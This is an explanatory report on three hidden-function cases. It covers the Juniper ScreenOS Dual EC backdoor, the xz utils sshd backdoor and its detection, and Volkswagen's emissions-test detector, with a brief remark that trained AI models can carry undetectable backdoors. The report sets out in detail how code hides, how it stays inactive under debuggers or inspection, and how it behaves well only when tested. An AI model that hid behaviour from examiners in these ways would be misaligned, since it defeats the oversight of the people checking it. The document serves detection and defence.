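The function `generate` never runs X9.31, although on a first reading it appears to do what Juniper described, which is to reseed X9.31 from Dual EC and then run X9.31 four times to fill the 32-byte buffer. The loop that should run X9.31 depends on `position`, a global variable that every function in the program shares. `generate` sets `position` to 0, but `reseed` then sets it to 32, so the loop's condition, `position < 32`, is already false when the loop starts. The buffer still contains the raw Dual EC output that `reseed` used to seed X9.31, and the rest of ScreenOS uses those 32 bytes as its random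 numbers.

Several experienced researchers read this routine, knowing that it probably contained a bug, and missed it. Willem Pinckaers was the first to point it out publicly, on Twitter. A loop counter is normally local to its own function, so a reader has little reason to check whether another function changes it. A reviewer who read `generate` without `reseed` would have reached the wrong conclusion. Checkoway and colleagues recommend writing cryptographic code so that a reviewer can understand each function or module in isolation.

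The bug that skipped the generator was already in versions of ScreenOS that Juniper considered clean, so the intruder had not written it. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who worked on the analysis, pointed out on his blog Cryptography Engineering that the "unauthorized code" behind the VPN problem contained hardly any code. The intruder had changed Q and the stored answers for the known-answer test, and apparently nothing else.

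### The other changes of 2008

Checkoway and colleagues examined dozens of ScreenOS releases going back nearly a decade to find out when the bug was introduced. The bug first appeared in version 6.2, released in October 2008, which also introduced Dual EC and several other changes that made an attack easier.

The other changes concern the handshake, called Internet Key Exchange (IKE), in which two VPN devices agree on encryption keys. Each device sends the other an unencrypted nonce, a random number used once. Each also chooses a private number and sends a value computed from it, which both sides use to work out the same secret. ScreenOS took its nonces and its private numbers from the same generator. An eavesdropper who knew d could recover the generator's state from a nonce, run the generator forward to the private number, and compute the keys.

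| | ScreenOS 6.1 | ScreenOS 6.2 | What it gave an eavesdropper who knew d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of seeds for X9.31 | Random data collected by the system | Dual EC | A generator whose state can be recovered |
| Reseeding | Every 10,000 calls | Every call | Dual EC output on every call, given the bug |
| Loop counter | Local | Global | Raw output, because X9.31 never ran |
| Length of nonces | 20 bytes | 32 bytes | Enough output to recover the state |
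| Nonces prepared in advance | No | Yes | An attack that usually needs only one connection |

The length of the nonce was critical because each byte missing from the output multiplies the number of candidates by 256. The search becomes impractical with fewer than about 26 bytes, so the 20-byte nonces of version 6.1 would have been too short. The IKE standards allow anything from 8 to 256 bytes, and an internet-wide scan had found that most devices used 20. Checkoway and colleagues know of no cryptographic advantage in using more than 20.

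The order in which the device generated its numbers also mattered, because the attack can run the generator forward but not backward. A nonce could expose the keys of its own connection only if the device generated it before the private number. ScreenOS 6.2 generated nonces in advance and refilled their queue before the queues of private numbers. With one simple configuration, the first four values after startup became nonces and the next two became private numbers. The first connection then used value 1 as its nonce and value 5 as its private number, so an eavesdropper could work forward from one to the other. If a busy device emptied its queues, this order could break down, and the eavesdropper would then need a nonce from an earlier connection. Someone who read only the code that assembled the messages would conclude that the private number was generated first, because ScreenOS assembled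 the private-number message before the nonce message.

Each of these changes has a possible innocent explanation. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, an earlier version of the study, Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues found that Dual EC took roughly 125 times as long as X9.31. Preparing nonces in advance would be a sensible way to hide that delay. The global counter looks like a programming error. If it was a backdoor at all, it was what Thomas and Francillon call a deniable one. The login password, in contrast, has an explicit code path and no plausible innocent purpose.

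Still, the combination is suspicious because the first four changes in the table were all necessary for the attack, the fifth made it much more convenient, and all five arrived in a single release. The earlier study attributes them to a mixture of deliberate decisions, accidents and oversights by ScreenOS's developers, but the firmware alone cannot show which changes were deliberate.

### Decrypting a real connection

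Checkoway and colleagues could not demonstrate the attack with the intruder's Q or Juniper's because they did not know d for either. So they bought a Juniper SSG 550M, generated their own Q with a known d, and put it into ScreenOS 6.3.0r12. They also had to update the stored answers for the known-answer test and a simple checksum on the firmware file. Their device had no certificate for checking signatures on firmware, so it accepted the modified file.

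They then set up three VPN configurations on the device, connected to each with the free program strongSwan, and recorded the traffic. For every connection, they recovered the generator's state from the nonce and listed the numbers the generator would produce next. To find the device's private number, they checked which of these led to the value the device had sent. They then computed the keys and decrypted the connection, using only the packets recorded from it.

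One of the three configurations used the older version of IKE with a preshared key, a password that both ends know. An eavesdropper needs that password as well as d, and the team used a password it already knew. A strong password would have protected the connection, but the researchers note that many real passwords are weak enough to guess. A password offered no protection in the newer version, IKEv2, because its encryption keys do not depend on it. The attack fails against a fourth type of configuration, which the researchers analysed but did not test, because the devices encrypt their nonces.

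The experiment confirmed the team's reading of the binary and showed that anyone who chose Q could passively decrypt VPN traffic. The 2012 intruder could therefore very likely do so, but the experiment did not show that anyone had, or that anyone knew d for Juniper's original Q.

### Why tests of the output could not reveal the change

The small example shows why a customer could not have noticed the new Q. With either Q = 5 or Q = 20, the states 1 to 22 produce each of the numbers 1 to 22 exactly once, but in a different order, so a tester who sees only the outputs finds the same spread of numbers. At full size, the output from the intruder's Q appears to have been cryptographically indistinguishable from that of earlier versions to anyone who did not know d. Cryptographers have since shown that a trained model can, in principle, have a backdoor that is undetectable in a similar sense.

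A test could, however, have revealed that the device was sending out raw Dual EC output, contrary to what Juniper had told its customers. In theory, Dual EC's output has a slight statistical bias, but Checkoway and colleagues estimated that an observer would need tens or hundreds of thousands of connections to detect it. A separate bug in ScreenOS made the raw output much easier to detect. The program dropped leading zeros when it converted Dual EC's numbers into bytes, so the first and thirty-first bytes of a nonce were never zero.

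In random nonces, each of those two bytes would be zero about once every 256 nonces. The chance that n random nonces contain no zero in either position is (255/256)²ⁿ, which falls below 1% after about 600 nonces. A customer who recorded that many handshakes and knew what to look for could have had good evidence that X9.31 was not running. But the pattern was the same with Juniper's Q and the intruder's, so it would not have exposed the 2012 change. The researchers found the pattern by reading the code, and nobody appears to have noticed it in network traffic before then.

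The device has a known-answer test that starts Dual EC from a fixed state and compares the output with a stored answer. A different Q gives a different output, so the intruder also replaced the stored answer to keep the test from failing. Juniper could have caught the new Q with a provenance check, by running the test with the answers from an earlier release.

Other faulty random number generators have been easier to detect. Between 2006 and 2008, the Linux distribution Debian shipped a version of the encryption library OpenSSL that used far too little random data. This version could produce so few different keys that researchers could list them all. They discovered the fault by observing the library's output.

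### Why certification missed the skipped generator

ScreenOS had also passed an official examination against the Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), which US government agencies require cryptographic products to meet. An accredited laboratory certified ScreenOS with X9.31 as its random number generator, but in the default configuration X9.31 never ran. ScreenOS used Dual EC instead, for which Juniper did not seek certification.

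The recommended test for a generator uses test vectors, which are fixed inputs with known correct outputs. The X9.31 function could pass this test whether or not the rest of ScreenOS ever called it. ScreenOS also included the checks for repeated X9.31 output that the standards required. In version 6.2 these checks were inside the loop that never ran, so they could not detect the problem either.

Checkoway and colleagues suggest two methods that might have worked. The first, coverage analysis, records which lines of a program run during a test, and would have shown that the X9.31 loop never ran. The second traces every random number that leaves the generator back to the function that produced it, and rejects any that did not come from an approved function. Both require the examiner to look at the whole program as it runs.

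### Who was responsible

The two intrusions were separate from each other and from Juniper's own changes. The dates below come mainly from Checkoway and colleagues, who caution that the file dates and those in the release notes and on Juniper's website do not match exactly.

- **October 2008:** Juniper releases ScreenOS 6.2, with Dual EC and the skipped generator.
- **August and September 2012:** The first releases with the intruder's Q appear.
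- **April 2013:** Version 6.3.0r17 appears, with the login password.
- **October 2013:** Juniper publishes its article about the two safeguards. By then the intruder's Q has been in its firmware for about a year.
- **December 2015:** Juniper announces both backdoors and releases patches.

Moore dated the password to late 2013, but Bloomberg's sources said the hackers added it when they returned in 2014. Both dates for the firmware are earlier than 2014, so Bloomberg's date is probably wrong.

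The first suspects were British and American intelligence agencies. Days after Juniper's announcement, The Intercept (2015) published a secret document from February 2011 showing that the British agency GCHQ could exploit security holes in 13 models of Juniper firewall, with the NSA's knowledge. The document predates both intrusions and does not show that either agency added code to ScreenOS.

In 2020, two people familiar with the case told Reuters that investigators blamed the Chinese government for the 2012 change, though neither person would describe the evidence. In 2021, Bloomberg named APT 5, a hacking group linked to that government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. By this account, the hackers stole a file of ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer in 2012, then returned soon afterwards and altered the code on a server where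 Juniper prepared new releases. Juniper detected breaches in 2012 and 2014 but took them for unrelated thefts of trade secrets. China's foreign ministry responded that China opposes all cyberattacks, and objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence.

Bloomberg reported that Juniper included Dual EC because the US Defense Department, the NSA's parent agency, required it for some future contracts. Its sources, a former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees, said that Juniper's engineers knew about the suspected backdoor when they added the algorithm. This fits a Reuters report that Juniper called Dual EC a "customer requirement" in a 2016 message to the security researcher Andy Isaacson. The Defense Department declined to discuss its relationship with Juniper. None of this reporting explains the global loop counter.

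### What Juniper has not disclosed

In July 2020, responding to questions from members of Congress, Juniper Networks (2020) attributed the intrusions to a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" that had been able to review and change the source code. The company withheld further details as proprietary. It also wrote that its use of Dual EC had neither caused nor aided the intrusion. That may be true of how the hackers got into Juniper's network, but Dual EC made it much easier for them to build a backdoor once inside. Without it, they would have had to add a mechanism for leaking keys, which would have given a reviewer far more to notice than one altered constant.

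Juniper has never explained how it generated its own Q. Some methods, such as deriving the constant from a published phrase, let outsiders verify that nobody is likely to know d, but there is no evidence that Juniper used one. Its first patch restored the old Q, and the code still skipped the other generator. Anyone who knew the old d could therefore decrypt VPN traffic again once customers had installed the patch. Juniper did not promise to remove Dual EC until January 2016, after press coverage of the researchers' results.

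Comparing a suspect version with a clean one cannot reveal a flaw that both contain. The comparison exposed the intruder's changes within days, but it did not expose an older problem in the version Juniper had chosen to treat as clean. According to Juniper's description of its safeguards, changing one constant should have been harmless. The researchers found the older problem only because they kept reading the code until they could explain why the change was not harmless.

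Juniper has not identified the customer that asked for Dual EC. According to Reuters, it told Congress that it had never investigated why it installed the algorithm. Checkoway and colleagues suggested that Juniper's source history, bug reports, internal emails and engineers' memories might provide answers. When Congress asked, Juniper said that none of the people involved in the decision still worked there, according to SecurityWeek's *Lawmakers Ask NSA About Its Role in Juniper Backdoor Discovered in 2015*.

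## How a half-second delay exposed the xz utils backdoor

In March 2024, Andres Freund found a backdoor in xz Utils, a free set of compression tools that almost all Linux distributions include. The researchers who analyzed ScreenOS knew from Juniper's announcement that it contained a backdoor, but Freund had no such warning. He works on the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft, and was taking unrelated measurements when he noticed a program using more processor time than it should.

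The backdoor was in liblzma, the xz library that other programs load to compress or decompress data. It targeted sshd, the server program that lets people log in to a machine over a network using SSH. On an affected machine, anyone with a particular private key could run commands without logging in.

### A noisy benchmark

Freund was checking whether a colleague's change to PostgreSQL slowed down work that the database does entirely in memory. The difference was only 1 or 2 per cent, and repeated runs varied more than he liked. He told the podcast Oxide and Friends (2024) that he looked at the list of running processes to see what else was using the processor, and occasionally saw sshd processes near the top.

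The machine was on the open internet, where automated programs constantly try to log in to any SSH server they can find. These attempts used wrong usernames, so sshd should have rejected them almost immediately. Freund saw the processes several times over some hours before investigating them with a profiler, a tool that records where a program spends its time. In a comment under LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024), he recalled that the profiler traced much of the time to liblzma, a compression library that sshd had no reason to use for a login, but could not identify the function responsible.

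This eventually reminded Freund of an error from about a month earlier. He ran automated tests of PostgreSQL under Valgrind, a tool that checks how a program uses memory. After some package updates, Valgrind had reported that code in liblzma was writing to memory it should not. He had failed to find the cause, silenced the warning and gone travelling, but his command history still showed what he had examined.

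Andres Freund timed a failed login at 0.299 seconds with a normal liblzma library and 0.807 seconds with the suspect one. The program making the connection used 0.202 seconds of processor time in both cases, so the extra half second came from the server, sshd. A debugger showed that sshd spent it before reaching `main`, the function where a C program's own code begins. sshd's libraries are fairly small, so loading them should not have taken that long.

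### Comparing active and inactive runs

Freund failed twice to reproduce the delay. He built xz from the source code on the project's GitHub page, but that copy worked normally. He also started sshd from a command line, and it ran at full speed. The delay appeared only when he started sshd through systemd, the program that manages background services on most Linux machines.

The second failure gave him a way to investigate, because he now had one binary that behaved in two different ways. He worked out which settings made the difference, and found that he did not need a running server at all. The command `sshd -h` exits at once, but it still loads liblzma. In these two commands, `env -i` clears all the settings that a program would normally inherit:

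```
env -i LANG=C /usr/sbin/sshd -h              # about 0.5 seconds
env -i LANG=C TERM=foo /usr/sbin/sshd -h     # about 0.01 seconds
```

`TERM` describes the user's terminal, and no ordinary library function should take fifty times as long because it is missing.

Freund next had to find where the fast and slow runs diverged. Ordinary profiling was too coarse, and the suspect code sometimes detected debuggers and stayed inactive, so he used Intel Processor Trace, a processor feature that records the exact path a program takes with little effect on its speed. He recorded a run of each kind, found the point where their paths separated, and set the debugger to stop just before it. The slow run went through a function called `_get_cpuid`, which was doing far more than the quick check of the processor type that its name suggests.

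At first Freund thought someone had tampered with Debian's copy of xz, because the malicious code appeared there but not in the source he had downloaded. He had started writing a report to Debian when he found the same code in the xz project's own release. The code referred to two test files that one of the project's maintainers, known as Jia Tan, had added. Jia Tan was also the project's security contact, so reporting the flaw the normal way would have alerted the attacker.

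On 28 March, Freund privately told Debian and a mailing list for Linux distributors. The next day, only a few days after he became sure that something was wrong, he published his findings on a public security list as *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). He wrote that he was not a security researcher and had not worked out what the hidden code checked for. But he could show that it had taken over a function that sshd uses during logins, which was enough to justify removing it. Other researchers needed several more days to discover the role of the private key.

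Without the attacker's key, an auditor could not have triggered the payload by trying different inputs. Freund still found the backdoor because the delay came from its setup code, which ran whether or not the attacker connected.

### How the hidden code reached the binary

Most free software projects keep their source code in a public repository managed with Git, a program that records every change. Many also publish an archive for each release, often called a tarball, which contains the source code and files that make it easier to build. Linux distributions commonly build their packages from the archive. The xz backdoor needed a file that was only in the archive, so Freund's build from GitHub was clean.

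Cox (2024), in *The xz attack shell script*, followed the steps by which the build turned the archive into a backdoored library:

1. The archive contained an altered copy of `build-to-host.m4`, a standard helper file for configuring a build. It searched the source folders for a file containing five letters or digits between two rows of hash signs.
2. The only match was `bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz`, which the project's notes described as a deliberately damaged file for testing. The helper swapped tabs with spaces and hyphens with underscores. This repaired the damage, and the file then decompressed into a script, which the helper ran.
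3. That script opened another test file, `good-large_compressed.lzma`. It repeatedly skipped 1,024 bytes and kept the next 2,048, reversed a simple substitution cipher on part of the result, and decompressed it into a longer script.
4. The longer script checked that it was running in a suitable build. It then edited the build instructions so that liblzma would include a ready-made piece of machine code, also hidden in the test files.

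A compression library needs odd-looking test files, including broken ones, and xz had a folder of them long before Jia Tan arrived. According to the folder's notes, many were made by hand and had no better source code than the files themselves, so a reviewer had no source text to compare those files with.

| | Public repository | Release archive |
|---|---|---|
| Test files with hidden code | Present | Present |
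| Altered helper that extracts it | Absent | Present |
| Library from an ordinary build | Clean | Clean |
| Library from a Debian or RPM package build on a suitable machine | Clean | Backdoored |

Anyone reading the whole repository would have seen some unexplained binary test files and nothing that used them. The archive contained the whole backdoor, but the only part in readable text was a few lines in a helper file, written in a notation that few programmers read comfortably. Lasse Collin, who had maintained xz for many years, later left the test files in the repository's history. His statement, *xz backdoor* (2024), explains that they are harmless without the missing trigger code.

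The statement also confirms that Jia Tan made and signed both backdoored archives, so they would have passed the kind of signature check that vsFTPd's infected package failed.

### When the backdoor stayed inactive

The backdoor had two sets of conditions, one for the build and one for the running program. The scripts added the hidden code only if:

- the build was for Linux on a 64-bit Intel-type processor;
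- it used the GNU compiler and linker;
- it produced a shared library and supported a feature called `ifunc`, which the backdoor needed in order to run early;
- it was part of a Debian or RPM package build (RPM is the package format of Fedora and Red Hat).

Freund thought the last condition was probably there to hinder investigators, who would tend to build the library on its own. Once it was in a packaged library, the code still did nothing unless:

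- the program's name was `/usr/sbin/sshd`;
- `TERM` was not set;
- `LANG`, the language setting, was set;
- `LD_DEBUG` and `LD_PROFILE`, which make the system report on how it loads libraries, were not set;
- it detected no debugger (it recognised some debuggers only part of the time).

These conditions distinguish a server in normal use from one being examined. A command typed at a terminal normally runs with `TERM` set, while a service that starts automatically may not. An investigator who ran sshd by hand, or switched on the system's diagnostic messages, would therefore see sshd behave normally.

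### Why the backdoor was slow

Debian and several other distributions modify OpenSSH's server program, sshd, so that it notifies systemd when it has started. The modified sshd loads a systemd library, which at that time loaded liblzma. The version OpenSSH releases does not use liblzma.

When a program starts, the dynamic linker loads the libraries it needs and fills in a table with the addresses of the functions it will call. Many distributions then make this table read-only, so that an attacker who later corrupts the program's memory cannot redirect those calls. The backdoor had to change the table before it became read-only, so it used `ifunc`, a feature that lets a library choose between versions of a function while the linker is still working. The legitimate purpose of `ifunc` in xz was to pick the fastest checksum routine for the processor.

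Because the backdoor ran before the linker had finished, it could not easily call ordinary library functions. It had to find the functions it needed by reading the symbol tables of the loaded libraries, which list function names and addresses. It then placed a hook in the linker. When the linker reached `RSA_public_decrypt`, which sshd uses to check signatures, the backdoor replaced the function's address with that of its own version.

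A program that looks up a function by name normally stores that name as text, which an auditor can find by listing the file's readable text. The xz attacker avoided this by encoding the names in a branching structure that the code followed one character at a time. Each character took a fair number of processor cycles, and the code repeated the process for the symbols in every library that sshd loads. Freund told the podcast that these lookups took up almost the entire half second, and that he probably wouldn't have noticed anything if the attacker had used less obfuscation.

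The read-only table forced the attacker to use this more complicated method, though it did not keep the backdoor out. Freund had been sceptical of protections that an attacker can get around, partly because they slow programs down. He said the case had made him value them more, since they can make an intrusion easier to notice.

### Jia Tan, and how far the releases spread

Jia Tan first wrote to the xz mailing list on 29 October 2021 with a harmless change. A second change, sent a month later, appeared to fix a problem with reproducing the project's builds. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how, between April and June 2022, correspondents complained about Collin's slow pace and called for a new maintainer. The correspondents' email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, and Cox thinks these people were probably fake. Collin was maintaining xz unpaid and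 had mentioned long-term mental health problems.

By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the repository directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) examined 1,020 changes to the project and found that Jia Tan mainly contributed code in 2022, then took over chores such as translations and the build system in 2023. In June 2023, another otherwise unknown contributor, "Hans Jansen", supplied the `ifunc` code. Przymus and Durieux say it is still unclear whether this was a genuine improvement or part of the plan.

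Jia Tan added the hidden code on 23 February 2024 and released version 5.6.0 the next day. Version 5.6.1 followed on 9 March. Debian added 5.6.0 to its "unstable" development branch within two days and to its testing branch on 5 March. The backdoored releases also reached Fedora's development version and the Fedora 40 beta. Arch Linux and NixOS distributed them too, but their versions of sshd did not load liblzma. On 28 March, the day of Freund's private report, Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to adopt 5.6.1.

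The backdoored code had therefore been publicly available for about five weeks and had mostly reached people who run pre-release systems. Debian returned to an older version of xz on 28 March, and Collin published clean releases two months later.

### How much of the discovery was luck

Freund wrote on LWN that the discovery had "required a lot of coincidences", and in the interview he listed several:

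- In another release cycle, he might have been reviewing code instead of measuring performance.
- His test machine had a server processor with slower cores and its speed boost switched off, which made the delay more conspicuous than it would have been on his laptop.
- He had turned off password logins. Otherwise he might have assumed that sshd was busy with the cryptography needed to check passwords.
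- Debian was still using 5.6.0. He was not sure he would have worked it out from 5.6.1, which Debian adopted on 27 March.

Freund also doubted that he would have investigated the slow logins without the earlier Valgrind errors. He had compiled PostgreSQL with frame pointers, which record how functions called one another and make profiling easier. The backdoor relied on the memory layout that programs have without frame pointers, so it wrote to the wrong place. These errors depended less on chance, because Fedora had recently begun to use frame pointers by default, and people testing Red Hat's distributions saw Valgrind errors in `_get_cpuid` by 4 March.

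Several people had seen Valgrind errors caused by the backdoor more than three weeks before Freund's report. On 8 March, Jia Tan, the maintainer behind the attack, made a change presented as a fix for the errors, but it was a distraction. The real fix came the next day, when Jia Tan replaced the two test files, saying that the originals had contained random data and that the new ones would be easier to reproduce. Nobody publicly objected. Anyone who took the errors for an ordinary bug had good reason to leave them to the maintainer.

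Freund had also dismissed the warning at first. Looking back, he thought the Valgrind report alone could have been enough, because it showed liblzma running at a point in the program's startup that made no sense. He pursued the problem the second time because he had two unexplained symptoms in the same library. He also had a day without meetings and enough experience with low-level tools to keep going when the debugger's output was nonsensical. It was unlikely that Freund in particular would find the backdoor that month, but much less surprising that a performance engineer who tests software under a memory checker noticed a slow program with a memory error.

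The attacker's mistakes mattered at least as much. The code looked up many more functions than it needed at startup. Freund estimated that a minimal version would have added perhaps tens of milliseconds, and that the attacker could have postponed the rest until somebody connected. Ten extra milliseconds would have lengthened his test login by about 3 per cent, which he would hardly have noticed in a list of processes. Jia Tan had also added the test files to 5.6.0 but no tests that used them until 5.6.1, which made Freund suspicious early in his investigation.

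The attacker's haste may explain some of this. In late January 2024, systemd developers discussed loading fewer libraries, and on 29 February one of them proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma at startup. That change would have cut the backdoor off from sshd. Freund thought the attacker had rushed the release to get ahead of the change, but there is no direct evidence for this.

A more careful version of the backdoor would still have left traces. The compiled library would have been larger than a clean one, the test files would have remained in the repository, and the address of `RSA_public_decrypt` would have pointed to the wrong library in a running sshd. But nobody routinely checked any of these. Freund was unsure how long the actual backdoor could have lasted, but did not think it would have been years. He thought a version that took only a few milliseconds would most likely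 have been found by someone investigating a break-in that used it.

### Checking a release against its source

Comparing each release archive with the repository is an obvious precaution, but a mismatch would not have proved tampering with xz, because its archives legitimately differ from the repository. *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025) is too optimistic in presenting xz as a case where a mismatch would have been proof.

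In *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, a 2025 post, Debian developer Otto Kekäläinen asked whether a diligent packager using Debian's recommended tools could reasonably have spotted the altered `build-to-host.m4` in xz 5.6.0. He concluded that they could not. Even the archive for xz 5.8.1, a later and clean release, adds a 26,434-line configuration script and dozens of other generated files to the source repository's contents, as well as a genuine 274-line `build-to-host.m4`. The one small clue in 5.6.0 was the altered file's version number, which the attacker had set to "serial 30" when genuine copies were at about 3 or 5.

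Another common precaution is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source in the same way gets a bit-for-bit identical binary. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) explains that independent rebuilding lets people verify that a binary came from its published source. This alone would not have exposed the xz backdoor, because two people who built the compromised archive as a Debian package could have got identical binaries, both containing the malicious code.

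In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (2025), NixOS developer Malka proposed getting around both problems by building the library twice, once from the release archive and once from the repository, and comparing the results. If the extra files in the archive are harmless, the two binaries should be identical, so nobody has to read thousands of generated lines. This method worked on a clean version of xz.

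Malka then tried the comparison on the backdoored 5.6.1, and the two binaries were again identical. NixOS does not build Debian or RPM packages, so the hidden script had stopped without adding anything. Malka set `RPM_ARCH`, the variable that the script checks for to detect an RPM build, and repeated the test. The library built from the archive was now 258 kilobytes, compared with 210 for the one built from the repository, and it contained an extra function, `_get_cpuid`. The method would have exposed the backdoor if Debian or Fedora had used it on their own package builds, but on any other system the binaries would have matched and wrongly suggested that the archive was safe.

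The comparison also requires software that builds reproducibly. Malka rebuilt 17 versions of the basic NixOS toolset, dated between 2017 and 2023, and xz was reproducible in all of them. Twelve of the versions had one or two other packages that were not reproducible, including the widely used compiler GCC until 2021.

Other proposals address differences between the repository and the release archive. PostgreSQL has made its release archives reproducible, so anyone can regenerate one from the repository and check that it matches. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* argues for wider use of this approach, on the grounds that reading generated files is tedious and reviewers should spend that time on the actual source code. But each project would have to adopt the approach, and Malka expects adoption to be slow.

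*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes restricting what each stage of a build may read. Compiling a library should require its source files but not its test data, so a build system could deny the compile stage access to the test folder. This would have kept the hidden code out of liblzma without anyone recognising it as malicious. An attacker who knew of the rule could try to hide the code in a file that compilation needs, but reviewers have more reason to read those files.

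Some researchers have started to automate the review. Kokkonis and colleagues look for backdoors in new changes and releases. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 marked the differences between a clean and a backdoored liblzma as malicious.

All the comparisons with the repository assume that the repository is clean. In a Debian discussion, *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), Vincent Bernat argued that if Debian had built from Git, the attacker would have put the altered helper there too. Another participant replied that more developers now build and test from Git than from archives, so more people might have run into the malicious code. Freund thought the attacker could have committed the helper to the repository without anyone noticing. On LWN, mdeslaur (2024) argued that the mismatch between the archive and the repository had made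 the backdoor easier to spot. The mismatch initially misled Freund, because his build from GitHub was clean. But once he knew that only one copy of the source produced the delay, comparing the two led him to the altered file.

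## Hidden functions that showed only outside the test bench

The xz backdoor stayed inactive when it detected a debugger, so sshd looked normal to anyone examining it with one. Similarly, the engine software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and kept the exhaust clean during them. Trains built by the Polish company Newag ran normally in service, but some would not start after a stay at an independent workshop.

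The Volkswagen software and the train locks are concealed conditional functions rather than secret logins. They change what a product does under conditions its buyers don't know about. They matter to an auditor because the Volkswagen software behaved well exactly where regulators examined it, and the trains would have passed any inspection that didn't meet the conditions for a lock. In both cases, people noticed the effects before they read the code, as FireEye did with the backdoor in SolarWinds' network software.

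### Volkswagen's cars on the road and in the laboratory

Regulators measure a new car's emissions on a chassis dynamometer, a fixture that holds the car in place while its wheels turn. The car follows a fixed speed profile. The profile for the American city test, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) points out that regulators publish these profiles so that anyone can repeat a test fairly, but that this also tells manufacturers exactly what a test looks like.

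Diesel manufacturers had a reason to use that knowledge. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine reduces nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful pollutants, but produces more soot, which wears out the filter that traps it. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, but the company had to meet a standard of 120,000.

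In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group that wanted to know how clean the cars were in ordinary use. Two Volkswagens emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed, although the same cars passed on a dynamometer. The engineers' report appeared in May 2014. California's air regulator began to investigate, and on 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally accused Volkswagen of cheating. Contag and colleagues put the excess at up to 40 times the permitted amount.

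Higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory do not prove cheating, because hills, cold weather and hard acceleration can raise any car's emissions. American law also lets a manufacturer weaken emission controls in some circumstances, such as to protect the engine, but the manufacturer must declare this when it applies for approval. *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) quotes the EPA's objection that Volkswagen's software switches were "neither described nor justified" in its applications. Someone had to read the software to show what the switches did.

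### How the engine software recognised a test

The cars used Bosch's EDC17 engine control unit. Contag and colleagues obtained its firmware from Volkswagen's website for repair shops and from enthusiasts who modify engine software for better performance. The enthusiasts also traded Bosch's function sheets, which document each part of the software in diagrams. The researchers could not be certain the sheets were authentic, so they checked the important functions against the binary.

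The sheets call the test detector the "customer-specific acoustic condition", as if it had to do with engine noise. Pared down and with new names, its logic looks like this:

```
if (engine_starting && temperatures_ok && pressure_ok)
    test_mode = 1;

/* t = time since the car got moving, d = distance driven */
for (i = 0; i < PROFILES; i++)
    if (d < lower(i, t) || d > upper(i, t))
        ruled_out[i] = 1;            /* stays set */

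if (all_set(ruled_out))
    test_mode = 0;

exhaust_gas = test_mode ? test_setting : road_setting;
```

The conditions in the first line were very easy to meet. In one version, the coolant, fuel and oil temperatures could be anywhere between −50 and 140 °C. Nearly every journey so began in test mode, and the software then checked for signs that the car was not on a dynamometer.

Each profile is a pair of curves that set the minimum and maximum distance a car could have covered by a given time during a particular test. A car on a motorway at 110 km/h travels about 57 kilometres in the time that FTP-75 takes to cover 17.77, so it soon leaves that profile. Once the car had left every profile at least once, the software switched to its road settings. The software could also leave test mode after a set number of engine revolutions, or a set time after the driver first pressed the accelerator far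 enough.

The detector could be inaccurate as long as it erred toward detecting a test. If it mistook a slow drive through town for a test, the car ran cleanly for longer than Volkswagen wanted, but mistaking a test for normal driving could have made the car fail. General Motors had used a much cruder detector in Cadillacs between 1991 and 1995. Tests then took place with the air conditioning off, so the car treated having it on as a sign of normal driving. General Motors paid an $11 million fine.

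Volkswagen's detector became more elaborate. Function sheets from 2005 and 2006 contain no distance profiles, those from later in 2007 contain five, and those from early 2009 contain seven. Over the same period, the number of engine subsystems that used the result grew from one or two to nine or more. Firmware for the Passat dated 3 December 2014 had ten profiles, and three of these also checked the steering wheel. If the driver held it more than 20 degrees from the centre for about a second, the software ruled out those three profiles, since nobody needs to steer a car on a dynamometer. California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen when this version appeared.

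The curves are the strongest evidence of intent, because several closely follow official test schedules. Software that controls engine noise does not need the distance a car covers during FTP-75. The binary reveals less about how the companies divided responsibility. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch wrote the code and that Volkswagen enabled it by setting its constants, including the curves. They found no sign that carmakers wrote any of the control unit's code.

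### Searching other firmware for the same function

The researchers found the detector by hand, then wrote a program, CurveDiff, to look for it elsewhere. The control unit's operating system has a standard function that reads a value off a curve. Firmware uses this function for many ordinary purposes, so CurveDiff looks for two calls that use the same time but different curves, and whose results set the lower and upper limits for a third value. It then extracts both curves and compares them with published emissions tests.

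CurveDiff successfully analysed 924 firmware images, taking less than two minutes each on average. It found the detector in 406 of them, and 333 of those had at least one active profile. In the other 73, the manufacturer had set the curves so that no journey could match. CurveDiff also found that the detector could affect exhaust gas recirculation in at least 268 images, and that it selected different settings in 247 of these.

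This search depends on knowing what to look for. In February 2016, Fiat Chrysler announced that its diesel cars had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test. A week later, a German environmental group alleged that the Fiat 500X exceeded emissions limits. Contag and colleagues looked for Volkswagen's detector in the 500X and did not find it. But the car's function sheet described two sets of rules for cleaning the catalyst that stores nitrogen oxides, one labelled "homologation", meaning official approval, and the other "real driving". The homologation rules could start a cleaning only during the first 1,600 seconds after the engine started, about the length of a standard test. After that, the car cleaned the catalyst less often and released more nitrogen oxides.

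This kind of timer doesn't need curves, so CurveDiff would miss it. The researchers found it because they had a specific complaint about a specific car and read the relevant part of its software. Fiat Chrysler had not acknowledged the function when their study appeared.

### Changing the test

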